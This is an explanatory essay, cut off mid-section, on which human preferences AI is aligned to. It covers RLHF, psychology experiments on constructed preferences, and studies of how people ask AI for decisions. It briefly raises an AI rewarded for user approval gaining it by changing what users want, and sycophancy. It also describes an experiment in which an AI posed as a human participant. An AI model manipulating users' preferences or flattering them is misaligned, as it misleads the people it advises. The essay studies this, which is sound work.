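# When people ask AI what they want: which preferences AI is aligned to

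## What alignment to preferences means, and why asking AI complicates it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with what people want or value. Values are hard to measure, so engineers mostly measure preferences instead. A preference is a person's ranking of options, whether they state it, show it in a choice or would hold it on reflection. In the standard procedure, a company shows people two answers from a model, asks which is better, and trains the model to give answers more like the ones they chose. This assumes that these people had a ranking to report, which is reasonable when one of the answers gets a sum wrong, but less so when someone asks an assistant what to do with their life, since they are asking partly because they don't know.

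A firm in another city has offered Maya, an invented user, a job at better pay, and she has a week to reply. She has no settled view. Her friends live in her current city, she is a little bored at work, and most days she avoids thinking about the offer. She asks an AI assistant whether she should go. The assistant asks her two questions, goes through the considerations and concludes that the move looks like a good step. Maya finishes the chat wanting to go, and gives the answer a thumbs-up.

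Which preference should an aligned assistant have served? There are at least four candidates:

- the preference she had before the chat;
- the one she had after it;
- the one she would have formed without AI;
- the one she would hold on reflection, with more information and more time.

Before the chat, Maya had almost no preference for the assistant to serve. The preference she had afterwards is too easy to serve, because if the assistant had favored staying, she might well have finished the chat wanting to stay and pressed the same button. Nobody can observe what she would have wanted without AI, because she did use it, and other people, such as her sister, could have influenced that preference too. If she would have wanted to stay, then her wish to go is an AI-influenced preference, meaning one that would have been different had she not used the system. What she would want after reflection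 is an appealing standard, but it may depend on how long she reflects, on what information and in whose company, and somebody has to decide those things.

### Six possible targets

An alignment target is what developers try to align a system to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguished six, mainly for the simple case of one person directing one AI agent. In Maya's case, these targets quickly diverge.

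| Target | The assistant does... | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | Answer the question. A bare "yes" would do. |
| Expressed intentions | what she means by what she says | Help her decide, or decide for her. Her question fits both. |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | Go by her past choices, or by the thumbs-up. |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and had the facts | Estimate what she would choose if she knew the rents, the job and herself better. |
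| Interest or well-being | what is best for her, objectively | Weigh income, health and friendships, whatever she happens to feel. |
| Values | what is morally right, by her own or her society's standards | Also count other people, such as a parent who depends on her. |

Gabriel finds problems with all of them. Literal obedience can miss what a person wants. King Midas got the gold he asked for, and one game-playing agent got a high score by steering a boat in circles without finishing the race. Intentions are a better target, but a person can intend something foolish or cruel, and may have no well-formed intention at all, which is roughly Maya's position. Revealed preferences are based on observable behaviour, but any stretch of behaviour fits many different sets of preferences, and people choose things that harm them. People with few opportunities also learn to want little, a point Gabriel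 takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances are usually called adaptive preferences.

Aligning AI to informed preferences requires someone to correct what people actually choose, and a fully informed person can still want something self-destructive. Aligning it to people's interests deals better with self-harm, but theft, for example, can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, though the main difficulty is then deciding who picks the principles.

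Maya's case is hard to classify because the list sorts targets by kind and ignores when a preference is held. Her "revealed preference" could be the one she showed before the chat or the one she showed afterward by pressing the button. Adaptive preferences are the closest match for her problem, except that a conversation, rather than hardship, changed what she prefers.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that in practice, efforts to align AI rely heavily on people's preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. It warns that these preferences may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. The mathematics does not require developers to use preferences. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to a system's behaviour, and according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), it could encode any of Gabriel's targets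 with minor modifications. What a system is aligned to therefore depends a good deal on where those numbers come from.

### From a choice to a training signal

The classic method for aligning chat assistants to people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version that became standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions rather than just continue text, and called the result InstructGPT.

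1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model then produced between four and nine answers to each of a further set of prompts, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
3. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the winners. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score.
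4. The first model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

No person takes part in the last step, because the reward model replaces the contractors, or annotators, as the field calls people paid to compare or rate answers. The method worked well. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the GPT-3 model it was trained from 85% of the time.

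Getting from "this one won" to a score takes a formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Give every answer a positive strength. The chance that a judge picks answer A over answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Now write each strength as exp(r), where r is the score and can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives:

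P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that A wins about 73 comparisons in 100, since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. If the scores are equal, A wins 50, and if A leads by two points, it wins about 88. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. A score therefore ranks an answer against other answers without showing whether any of them is good.

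Training uses the formula in reverse, working out scores from the recorded choices. For each choice, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. If the model scores A one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picked A and 1.31 when the annotator picked B. The algorithm adjusts the scores to make the average penalty across all comparisons as small as it can.

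Comparisons between AI answers measure an annotator's preferences only if the annotator already has those preferences when asked. The Bradley-Terry model, as Lambert explains, assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that each choice is a noisy reflection of it. The annotator may sometimes pick the weaker answer, but these errors should not depend on which answer was on the left or on earlier comparisons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a wider family of models in which people choose the better option most of the time and err at random. A parameter in those models, usually written β, sets how often they err. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows, the error rate falls towards zero.

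When annotators' choices split evenly between two answers, the formula gives the answers equal scores, whatever the reason for the split. The annotators may find the answers equally good, they may form two camps that disagree fiercely, or they may have no view and click to reach the next item. Survey researchers call that last kind of response a non-attitude. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF rests on two premises that its users seldom check, namely that the annotator has a preference and that the task captures it. They think both premises plausibly hold when one answer is clearly better, but often fail on questions of value, where people tend to give constructed preferences, which they form when asked.

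Aligning AI to preferences also requires choosing whose preferences to use. Ouyang and colleagues cite Gabriel's list and say that, for simplicity, they aimed at the user's intention. But their annotators had not written most of the prompts and could not see the context in which customers wrote them. An annotator given a question like Maya's would be choosing between two pieces of advice to a stranger.

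### Where human feedback stands in current training

RLHF is now one of several methods used in training. In the September 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes training in which a growing share of the computing goes to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model made the method famous, still finished training with a stage that used both checked problems and reward models trained on preferences.

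Models also do much of the comparing. A human comparison costs at least a dollar, sometimes more than ten, while a comparison by a strong AI model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, one form of this AI feedback, people write a set of principles (the constitution), and a model revises answers to fit them and judges which of two answers fits better. A more recent form uses rubrics, which are checklists that a model typically writes for each prompt and then applies to the answers.

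Companies do not disclose how much of the preference data behind their latest models comes from people. Lambert thinks that AI feedback has clearly not replaced human data and that companies guard their human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human choices are noisy but not very biased, whereas AI judgements are consistent but pass hidden biases on to every model trained on them.

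The split matters for Maya because no program can check whether she should take the job. The training signal for this kind of advice has to come from human choices, AI judgement or written principles. Only some of these provide a preference-based objective, a training goal that scores a system by how well its behaviour satisfies human preferences. A constitution could instead require the assistant to help people reach their own decisions, even if they would rather be told what to do. An AI judge is harder to classify because earlier human ratings are one likely source of its standard for good advice.

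### Revealing, changing and forming a preference

In the original example, Maya had no view either way, and the chat formed a preference. If she had been leaning towards the move for weeks and had looked at flats online, but had not quite admitted it to herself, the chat would have revealed a preference. This is a discovered preference, one she already had in outline and came to recognise. If she had told her sister that morning that she would turn the job down, the chat would have changed a preference.

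The borders are not sharp. If Maya dropped her plan to stay because the assistant corrected a mistake about rents, she is better informed but her aims have not changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that alignment methods can be extended to cover this case by aiming at what a person would want if she knew more. They see no such remedy when her values themselves change. If Maya now cares more about her career and less about her friends, she has not corrected an error, and her later preference is no better informed than her earlier one. Forming a preference differs from both cases because there is no earlier ranking to compare with the new one. Maya already cared about money, her friends and not being bored, but she had no weighting of one against another until the assistant's answer supplied it.

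In every version, Maya ends the evening wanting to go, notices that the answer agrees with her, and presses thumbs-up. The company's record contains her question, the answer and one positive mark, but not what she wanted at breakfast. Lambert notes that such buttons are among the most common ways to collect user feedback, and that some companies may train on the marks while others only use them for evaluation. Lambert also notes that some algorithms can learn from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without a second answer to compare. If a company trains on the mark, it reinforces answers of this kind by the same amount whether the answer found Maya's preference, reversed it or created it.

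When the chat formed Maya's preference, her rating is nearly circular, because she judged the answer by a standard it gave her. A system rewarded in training for satisfying users can earn that reward by giving them what they already want or by changing what they want to match its answers. Whether current systems change users' preferences to any serious extent is an empirical question that the thumbs-up doesn't help answer.

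Lambert mentions an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Using a paid annotator reduces that problem, because someone with no stake in Maya's plans is harder to flatter about them. But the annotator has no access to either her old preference or her new one.

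To tell the cases apart, someone would have to ask Maya which way she was leaning before she had opened the chat, and the question itself might give her a leaning she didn't have. Her answer still wouldn't be enough to isolate the assistant's effect, because phone calls, bad nights and a talk with her boss could also sway her during the week she spends deciding. For that, researchers need a comparison group of people who faced the same choice but did not ask an AI.

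## Laboratory experiments in which the way of asking forms the preference

Psychologists have compared the answers of people who were given the same options but asked different questions about them. If a person already has a ranking of the options, two equivalent questions should reveal the same ranking. This principle is called procedure invariance. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) compares it to weighing two objects, where a pan balance and a sliding scale agree on which is heavier. A company that trains a model on people's choices relies on this principle, because it wants those choices to reflect more than the layout of the task.

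### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In each pair, the "P bet" offered a high probability of a modest win, and the "$ bet" offered a lower probability of a large one. This was one of the pairs:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
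|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

A bet's expected value is its average payout per play over many plays. The two bets have nearly equal expected values, so a student could reasonably prefer either.

The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the P bet should ask more for it. But in 83% of the cases where students had chosen the P bet, they put a higher price on the $ bet. When they had chosen the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 6% of the time.

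Random slips don't explain such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it, and it could not fit the data. (The Bradley-Terry model makes a similar assumption about annotators.) Indifference doesn't explain the pattern either, because students rated their preference for the P bet just as strong when they went on to reverse it as when they stuck to it.

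Lichtenstein and Slovic think people approach the two tasks differently. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win, here $16, and lower it too little to account for the odds. On average, the students priced the $ bets $3.56 above their expected value and the P bets 7 cents below. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more. One student explained that his valuation of the $ bet changed when "it wasn't being compared with something".

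In another experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and three rounds of each question. Eleven of them still reversed at least once, and the experimenter then tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only when the experimenter explained that he could use their answers as a money pump. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. A transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released shows how a money pump works. The student chose the safer bet three times out of three, but his final prices were 550 points for the riskier bet and 400 for the safer one. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer one he prefers, buy the safer one back for 400, and repeat the cycle, gaining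 150 points each time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same result from gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Reversals also occur outside gambling. Slovic describes a study of two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people had to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people who choose look for a reason that is easy to defend, such as saving more lives, while people who fill in a number have to trade lives against money.

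### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for a product. 55 business students were shown six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their US social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a student actually buying one of the products.

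| Product | Average top price, students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Average top price, students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The order of similar products hardly changed. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the lesser one. So they could rank a keyboard against a trackball, but had no settled ranking of a keyboard against $30. The paper's title refers to this combination of an arbitrary starting point and later answers that stay consistent with it. Someone who has just agreed to pay $25 for ordinary wine, for example, will value the better bottle at more than $25.

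The first number people consider also seems to affect the price they name more than later numbers do. In another of the experiments, 44 students heard three unpleasant sounds. Before naming their price for hearing each sound again, they considered a hypothetical payment. For some students the payments were 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and for others the order was reversed. By the third sound everyone had considered all three amounts, but those who had started at 90 cents still wanted 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who had started at 10.

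Other researchers have struggled to reproduce effects this large. In 2012 the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported that arbitrary numbers had very weak effects on the prices people gave for ordinary goods, and none on the prices they gave for lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the experiments with unpleasant sounds and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A threefold difference in price among 55 students is therefore a poor guide to how much an arbitrary number usually influences people. Researchers have reproduced preference reversals much more reliably.

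### Swapped photographs

The next experiment involved no numbers, unlike the previous two, which concerned money and whose findings could be explained by people being bad with numbers. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

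Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) immediately. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. Similarity between the faces made no difference. Participants with unlimited time to decide noticed more, but still only about a quarter of the swaps at the time.

In the other cases people explained a choice they had not made. Some pointed to features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found it among supermarket customers tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found it among people comparing AI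 answers.

A participant who misses the swap may still prefer the face she first chose. She may have forgotten which face it was, trusted the experimenter, and made up a reason to be helpful. In that case, she has only misreported her preference. If the swap has changed her preference, she should keep favouring the face she originally rejected when she chooses again.

### Swaps that change later choices

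In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues ran this test with 40 people. After the first round of choices, swaps and explanations, participants saw all the pairs again and chose a second time, without swaps. When there had been no swap in the first round, they picked the same face again 93% of the time. This fell to 57% after a swap, and to 44% after a swap they had not noticed, which means that after an unnoticed swap they chose the face they had originally turned down more than half the time.

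They had also spent longer looking at that face, and people tend to warm to what they see more of. To check this, the researchers had another group hold and study the rejected photograph for ten seconds, without any pretence that they had chosen it. This group stuck to its first choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for a group that went through the swaps. The groups had only 20 people each, so the gap is uncertain, but extra viewing time doesn't seem to account for the whole effect, and believing that one made the choice seems to matter.

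Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested political attitudes instead and followed up a week later. In two Swedish experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to return schools to state control. They then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, turning agreement into disagreement or the reverse. Participants could change any answer they thought was wrong. They corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own.

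A week later, participants answered the same questions on paper. Of the altered answers they had accepted, 41% in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original. Of the answers the tablet had not altered, 12% and 17% had changed sides.

This comparison overstates the effect a little, because people were better at catching changes to views they held confidently, so the changes they accepted were more often to weaker views. Comparing all the altered answers, including those people corrected, with the untouched ones is fairer, since the tablet altered answers at random. By the end of the first session, the altered answers had moved 12 or 13 points further towards the false answer on a 100-point scale than the untouched ones had. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. This modest shift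 came from one brief exchange in which nobody offered an argument.

Half the participants also had to explain their answers. Among the altered answers that participants accepted, giving reasons added about ten points to the immediate shift, and Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people talk themselves into the new view. The evidence for this is less solid, because those who had to give reasons also caught more of the alterations, so the ones they missed may have involved views they held less strongly. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about three points, which was not statistically significant in either experiment.

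Participants who described themselves as politically engaged caught no more of the alterations than anyone else. Participants were more likely to catch an alteration if they were confident in that answer or had scored well on a short test of analytical thinking.

### When people construct a preference

Slovic takes preference reversals as evidence that people often build a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already have. Simon et al. (2008) describe the same pattern in a wider literature, in which people are unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding.

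Slovic limits this claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, careers, homes and surgical treatments. People facing such options often have several goals that they can't measure in a common unit, and they haven't settled how much of one they would give up for another. So they use shortcuts. They may start from a number in front of them and adjust it, choose the option that is best on the most important point, or think of new considerations in favour of one option until it is clearly ahead. Which shortcut they use depends partly on the wording of the question, the time they have and the form the answer has to take.

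People are therefore more likely to construct a preference as they answer when their goals conflict or the choice is unfamiliar. Lack of practice also makes this more likely, and the best evidence for that comes from economists who tried to eliminate preference reversals.

### Whether practice reveals a preference or creates one

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit psychologists' work on preference reversals as it applied to economics. As Slovic tells it, they listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might make participants behave oddly. They added special incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes or put cash on the desk in front of participants, and still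 found them. Reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

In 1996 Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people facing an unfamiliar task respond impulsively at first, but with practice and incentives their choices settle on preferences they had in some form all along. If so, reversals would be beginners' mistakes. Some of the betting students fit this description, including one who admitted that he had not been thinking about the odds when he set his price.

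But people can learn to be consistent without having had a consistent preference before. A money pump takes money from people whose choices contradict each other, and any consistent ranking will stop it, including one that the person has just made up. Ariely and colleagues had small groups of students bid over nine rounds for the chance to earn money by listening to unpleasant sounds. The bids within each group drew closer together, but groups that had first considered a payment of 10 cents never converged with groups that had first considered a dollar. The 10-cent groups ended up earning 8 cents per sound, and the dollar groups 59 cents. Given the trouble with replications, this example should be treated with some caution, but Plott's argument has the same logical gap without it.

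Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, defended stable preferences on different grounds in 2008. He argued that people have inherent preferences, which may lie dormant until they experience the thing they are choosing. A shopper might pick the "medium" pillow because it sits between soft and firm on the shelf, but how well she sleeps on it does not depend on the other pillows. I find this defence the more persuasive because it accounts for regret. If the way of asking entirely determined what people wanted, it would be hard to explain why they are sometimes disappointed when they get it.

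Both sides can accept that some preferences are firmer than others, and Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a firm one. It stays the same over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related views. The swapping experiments make stability over time a less reassuring test, since a view may be stable only because nothing has disturbed it. The Swedish participants' political answers that had not been swapped barely changed in a week, and people shown the same faces twice nearly always chose the same one. By this test they had real preferences, yet many accepted the opposite as their own and some kept to it afterwards.

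People who miss a swap may still have had a preference. Johansson and colleagues point out that people also miss about half of the reversals in surveys on prominent moral issues. If missing a swap meant having no preference, half of the public would have no real view on those issues. It seems more plausible that many people lean one way, but not firmly enough to resist being told that they lean the other.

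### Which questions to an AI leave the most room

For many of the questions people ask an AI, their preferences are already largely formed. Someone who asks for the cheapest train to Leeds knows what she wants and lacks only a fact. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe may not know what she wants tonight, but she knows what she likes from eating thousands of dinners. If she hates coriander, a bad suggestion won't make her enjoy it. Going by the Swedish results, people with confident views on a political issue are also harder to sway, though confidence on that issue is a better sign of this than a general interest in politics.

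Preferences are likely to be easiest to shape when someone faces a choice for the first time, has conflicting goals, and will get little or no feedback before deciding. Decisions about whether to change careers, move in with a partner, have an optional operation or cut off a relative fit this description, as do political and moral questions that a person has never had to think about. People also have good reason to want advice on these questions.

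Even here, Maya's separate likes and dislikes may be as settled as the business students' ranking of the wines, leaving only how she weighs them against each other undecided.

Human advisers can also shape the preferences they ask about. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on doctors who explain the treatments and leave the decision to the patient. If the patient is still forming a preference, the doctor's explanation helps to construct it, even though this approach appears to respect a preference the patient already has. MacLean wants doctors to help construct preferences consciously and without dominating the patient.

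The way an assistant asks questions could matter as much as its advice. If it asks Maya whether her friends or her career matter more, she has to choose, and Slovic's findings suggest that she will lean towards whichever is easier to defend as important. If it asks how much extra pay would make up for seeing her friends only twice a year, she has to think in money, and will probably give the salary more weight. She could answer both questions sincerely and still choose a different city each time.

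## How often people ask AI what to think or do

A sizeable minority of the questions people ask AI assistants are about careers, partners and other unfamiliar choices, where an adviser has the most room to shape a preference. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users. A model then picked out the conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, rather than asking for facts or general opinions. There were about 38,000 of these, or 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

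The figure for ChatGPT seems to be higher than Claude's. On 29 November 2026, the New York Times reported that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, according to an internal OpenAI document, and that nearly half of these were about relationships and other interpersonal problems. According to Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, an OpenAI employee shared the document with the newspaper, and the company has not published the figure. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) cites the same document. Without OpenAI's definition of life advice, it is hard to know whether ChatGPT's users ask for more of it than Claude's or whether OpenAI counted more kinds of conversation.

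OpenAI's public statistics don't show how often people ask AI what to think or do, because their categories are too broad. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages from individual accounts into asking, doing and expressing, and "asking" presumably covers both a question about train times and one about whether to get divorced. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, when the same data are sorted by topic, "practical guidance" grew from 26.1% of requests in July 2024 to 28.1% in September 2026, but that category includes tutoring and how-to questions. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the same period, so people increasingly use ChatGPT outside work.

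None of these counts separates people who want help with a decision from people who want someone else to make it.

### Eight ways of asking

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal questions by how much the user leaves to the AI. In oracle use, a person asks the AI to supply the interpretation, judgement, decision or words. In non-oracle use, the person asks for information or technical help and does the rest. The paper distinguishes four tasks, each with an oracle role and a non-oracle counterpart.

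| Task | Oracle role | Example prompt | Non-oracle role | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
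| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker | "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | Strategist | "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor | "Can you make my email more concise" |

Maya used the assistant as a decision-maker when she asked her question about the job. If she had asked how each choice might turn out, she would have used it as a strategist.

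Some roles involve people's preferences more than others. Someone who asks for a text saying she can't make it has already decided not to go and needs only the wording. Decision-maker and evaluator requests involve preferences more directly, because the AI may supply the ranking itself. Phrasing also affects how a request is classified. "What should I do tonight?" counts as a request for a decision, though many people who type it just want a few ideas. In other respects the researchers counted cautiously, leaving out messages in which people only described their situation or feelings, even if they were hoping for advice.

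The researchers gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, definitions and examples, and it sorted each message into one of the eight roles or a ninth category for everything else, such as factual questions and fiction. To check the model, two experts independently sorted 219 messages. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, and is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was about 0.67 between the two experts, 0.71 between the model and one expert, and 0.65 between the model and the other. So the model was about as good at this as a third expert, though the judges still disagreed on up to three messages in ten. One expert also checked 100 messages that the model had put in the ninth category, and agreed on 98.

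### Public chat logs and donated ones

The researchers first applied the method to two public collections. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, from which they took 60,376 English prompts with personal or subjective content. ThoughtTrace is more recent and contains 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people wrote to various models. The model found one of the eight roles in 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts.

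In both collections, over 90% of the personal questions about beliefs (the first two rows of the table) were oracle use, partly because the alternatives are unusual things to ask. The researchers invented a counterpart for every oracle role, whether or not people used it, and few people who have just argued with their manager will ask which factors shape the fairness of criticism. Questions about what to do were more evenly split. Oracle use made up 44% of them in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace, so people wanted options or approaches slightly more often than a decision. Oracle use made up 56% of writing requests in WildChat and 52% in ThoughtTrace.

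In ThoughtTrace, oracle use was more common among men, people under 34 and those who used AI at least weekly. When the researchers considered several traits together, only age and gender still predicted oracle use.

Over the 16 months of WildChat data, interpreter and evaluator requests grew as a share of personal questions, while strategist requests shrank. As a share of all prompts, only the growth in interpreter requests was statistically significant.

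People may behave differently in chats they expect researchers to read, so Cheng and colleagues also built a tool for donating data from private ones. Donors uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude history, the tool labelled each message, and the donors shared the labels but not the text. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used AI for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations, and 52 of those finished. They donated data on 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. These 52 are hardly typical users, since they use AI a lot and were willing to let a program go through their chats.

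Among the donors, oracle use rose as a share of personal questions from one three-month period to the next, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation measures how steadily the share rose, from 0 for no straight-line trend to 1 for a perfectly straight rise, but it doesn't measure how much the share rose.

As a share of all messages, oracle use rose from 7.3% in the earliest period to 13.0% in the latest, but this trend was weaker (a correlation of 0.42) and not statistically significant. The 7.3% is also unreliable because it represents six of only 82 messages, all from three people, while the latest period contains 23,714 messages from all 52 people. Some of the rise could come from people who joined later and had asked this way from the start. The AI models also changed over those years, which may have changed how people talked to them.

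The last two years of data, from September 2024 to August 2026, are more informative because they contain many more messages. In that period, the odds that a message about work or learning asked for a decision grew by 35% a year. The odds that a message asked for a judgement grew by 49% a year for work and 31% for relationships. Requests for decisions about relationships did not grow, and ghost-writing declined in both areas. These donors seem to have increasingly asked AI to make judgements rather than write for them, so the trend is more relevant to preferences than the overall share suggests. But this calculation pools everyone's messages, so a few heavy users could account for the trend.

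All these figures are shares of messages, not of decisions, so forty messages from one person about a breakup count for more than a single message from someone who then accepts a job. The researchers also didn't measure what people wanted before or after they asked. A rise in oracle use therefore means there were more occasions on which AI could influence people's preferences, but not necessarily that it influenced more of them.

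### What users believe about their own use

Before uploading anything, the donors said which of the eight roles they used AI for and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked decision-maker fourth, though it was the most common role, and deliberator second, though it was second to last.

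Donors mostly erred by underestimating how often they used AI in oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most frequent, the donor had left it out or put it in the bottom three 48% of the time. For non-oracle roles, this happened 17% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that people are often unaware of their oracle use. People may instead know what they type but describe it differently. The survey offered "Decide what I should do" and "Help me think through possible options or next steps", and someone who asks for a plan for the evening could honestly tick the second. Afterwards, 51 of the 52 accepted the tool's analysis as accurate. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people in the swapping experiments readily accepted false records of their own choices. But the tool also showed donors examples of their own prompts, so they could check the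 labels against those.

About two thirds of the donors said the results surprised them, and one "felt a little gross". Another said that under stress, or when facing big decisions, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me", but that otherwise they prefer to work things out themselves. If that is common, people are most likely to let AI decide for them when they are least sure what they want.

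Asked about their AI use in general, 23 donors said they used it more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and 4 wanted to use it more. For personal questions, 24 wanted an assistant to balance telling them what to do equally with helping them reach their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards being helped to reach their own, and 6 leaned towards being told. Asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for answers about what to think or do.

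The way the donors were asked may have partly shaped these wishes. They stated them just after seeing charts that divided their messages into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and the second is easier to defend. A separate experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that how people are asked affects what they choose. In it, 198 people compared ordinary answers with answers from models the researchers had trained to leave more of the judgement to the user. People who were asked to pick the answer they preferred chose the trained models' answer 46% of the time. People who were told to pick as if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves chose it 53% of the time. The difference is small, but it changes which kind of answer the majority chose.

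### Why people ask for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 520 people to find out whether people treat an AI differently from a person. Each participant picked a real decision they were unsure about, such as whether to accept a job offer, and discussed it over six to eight turns. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others believed they were talking to another participant, but it was an AI that posed as a human and delayed its replies to be convincing.

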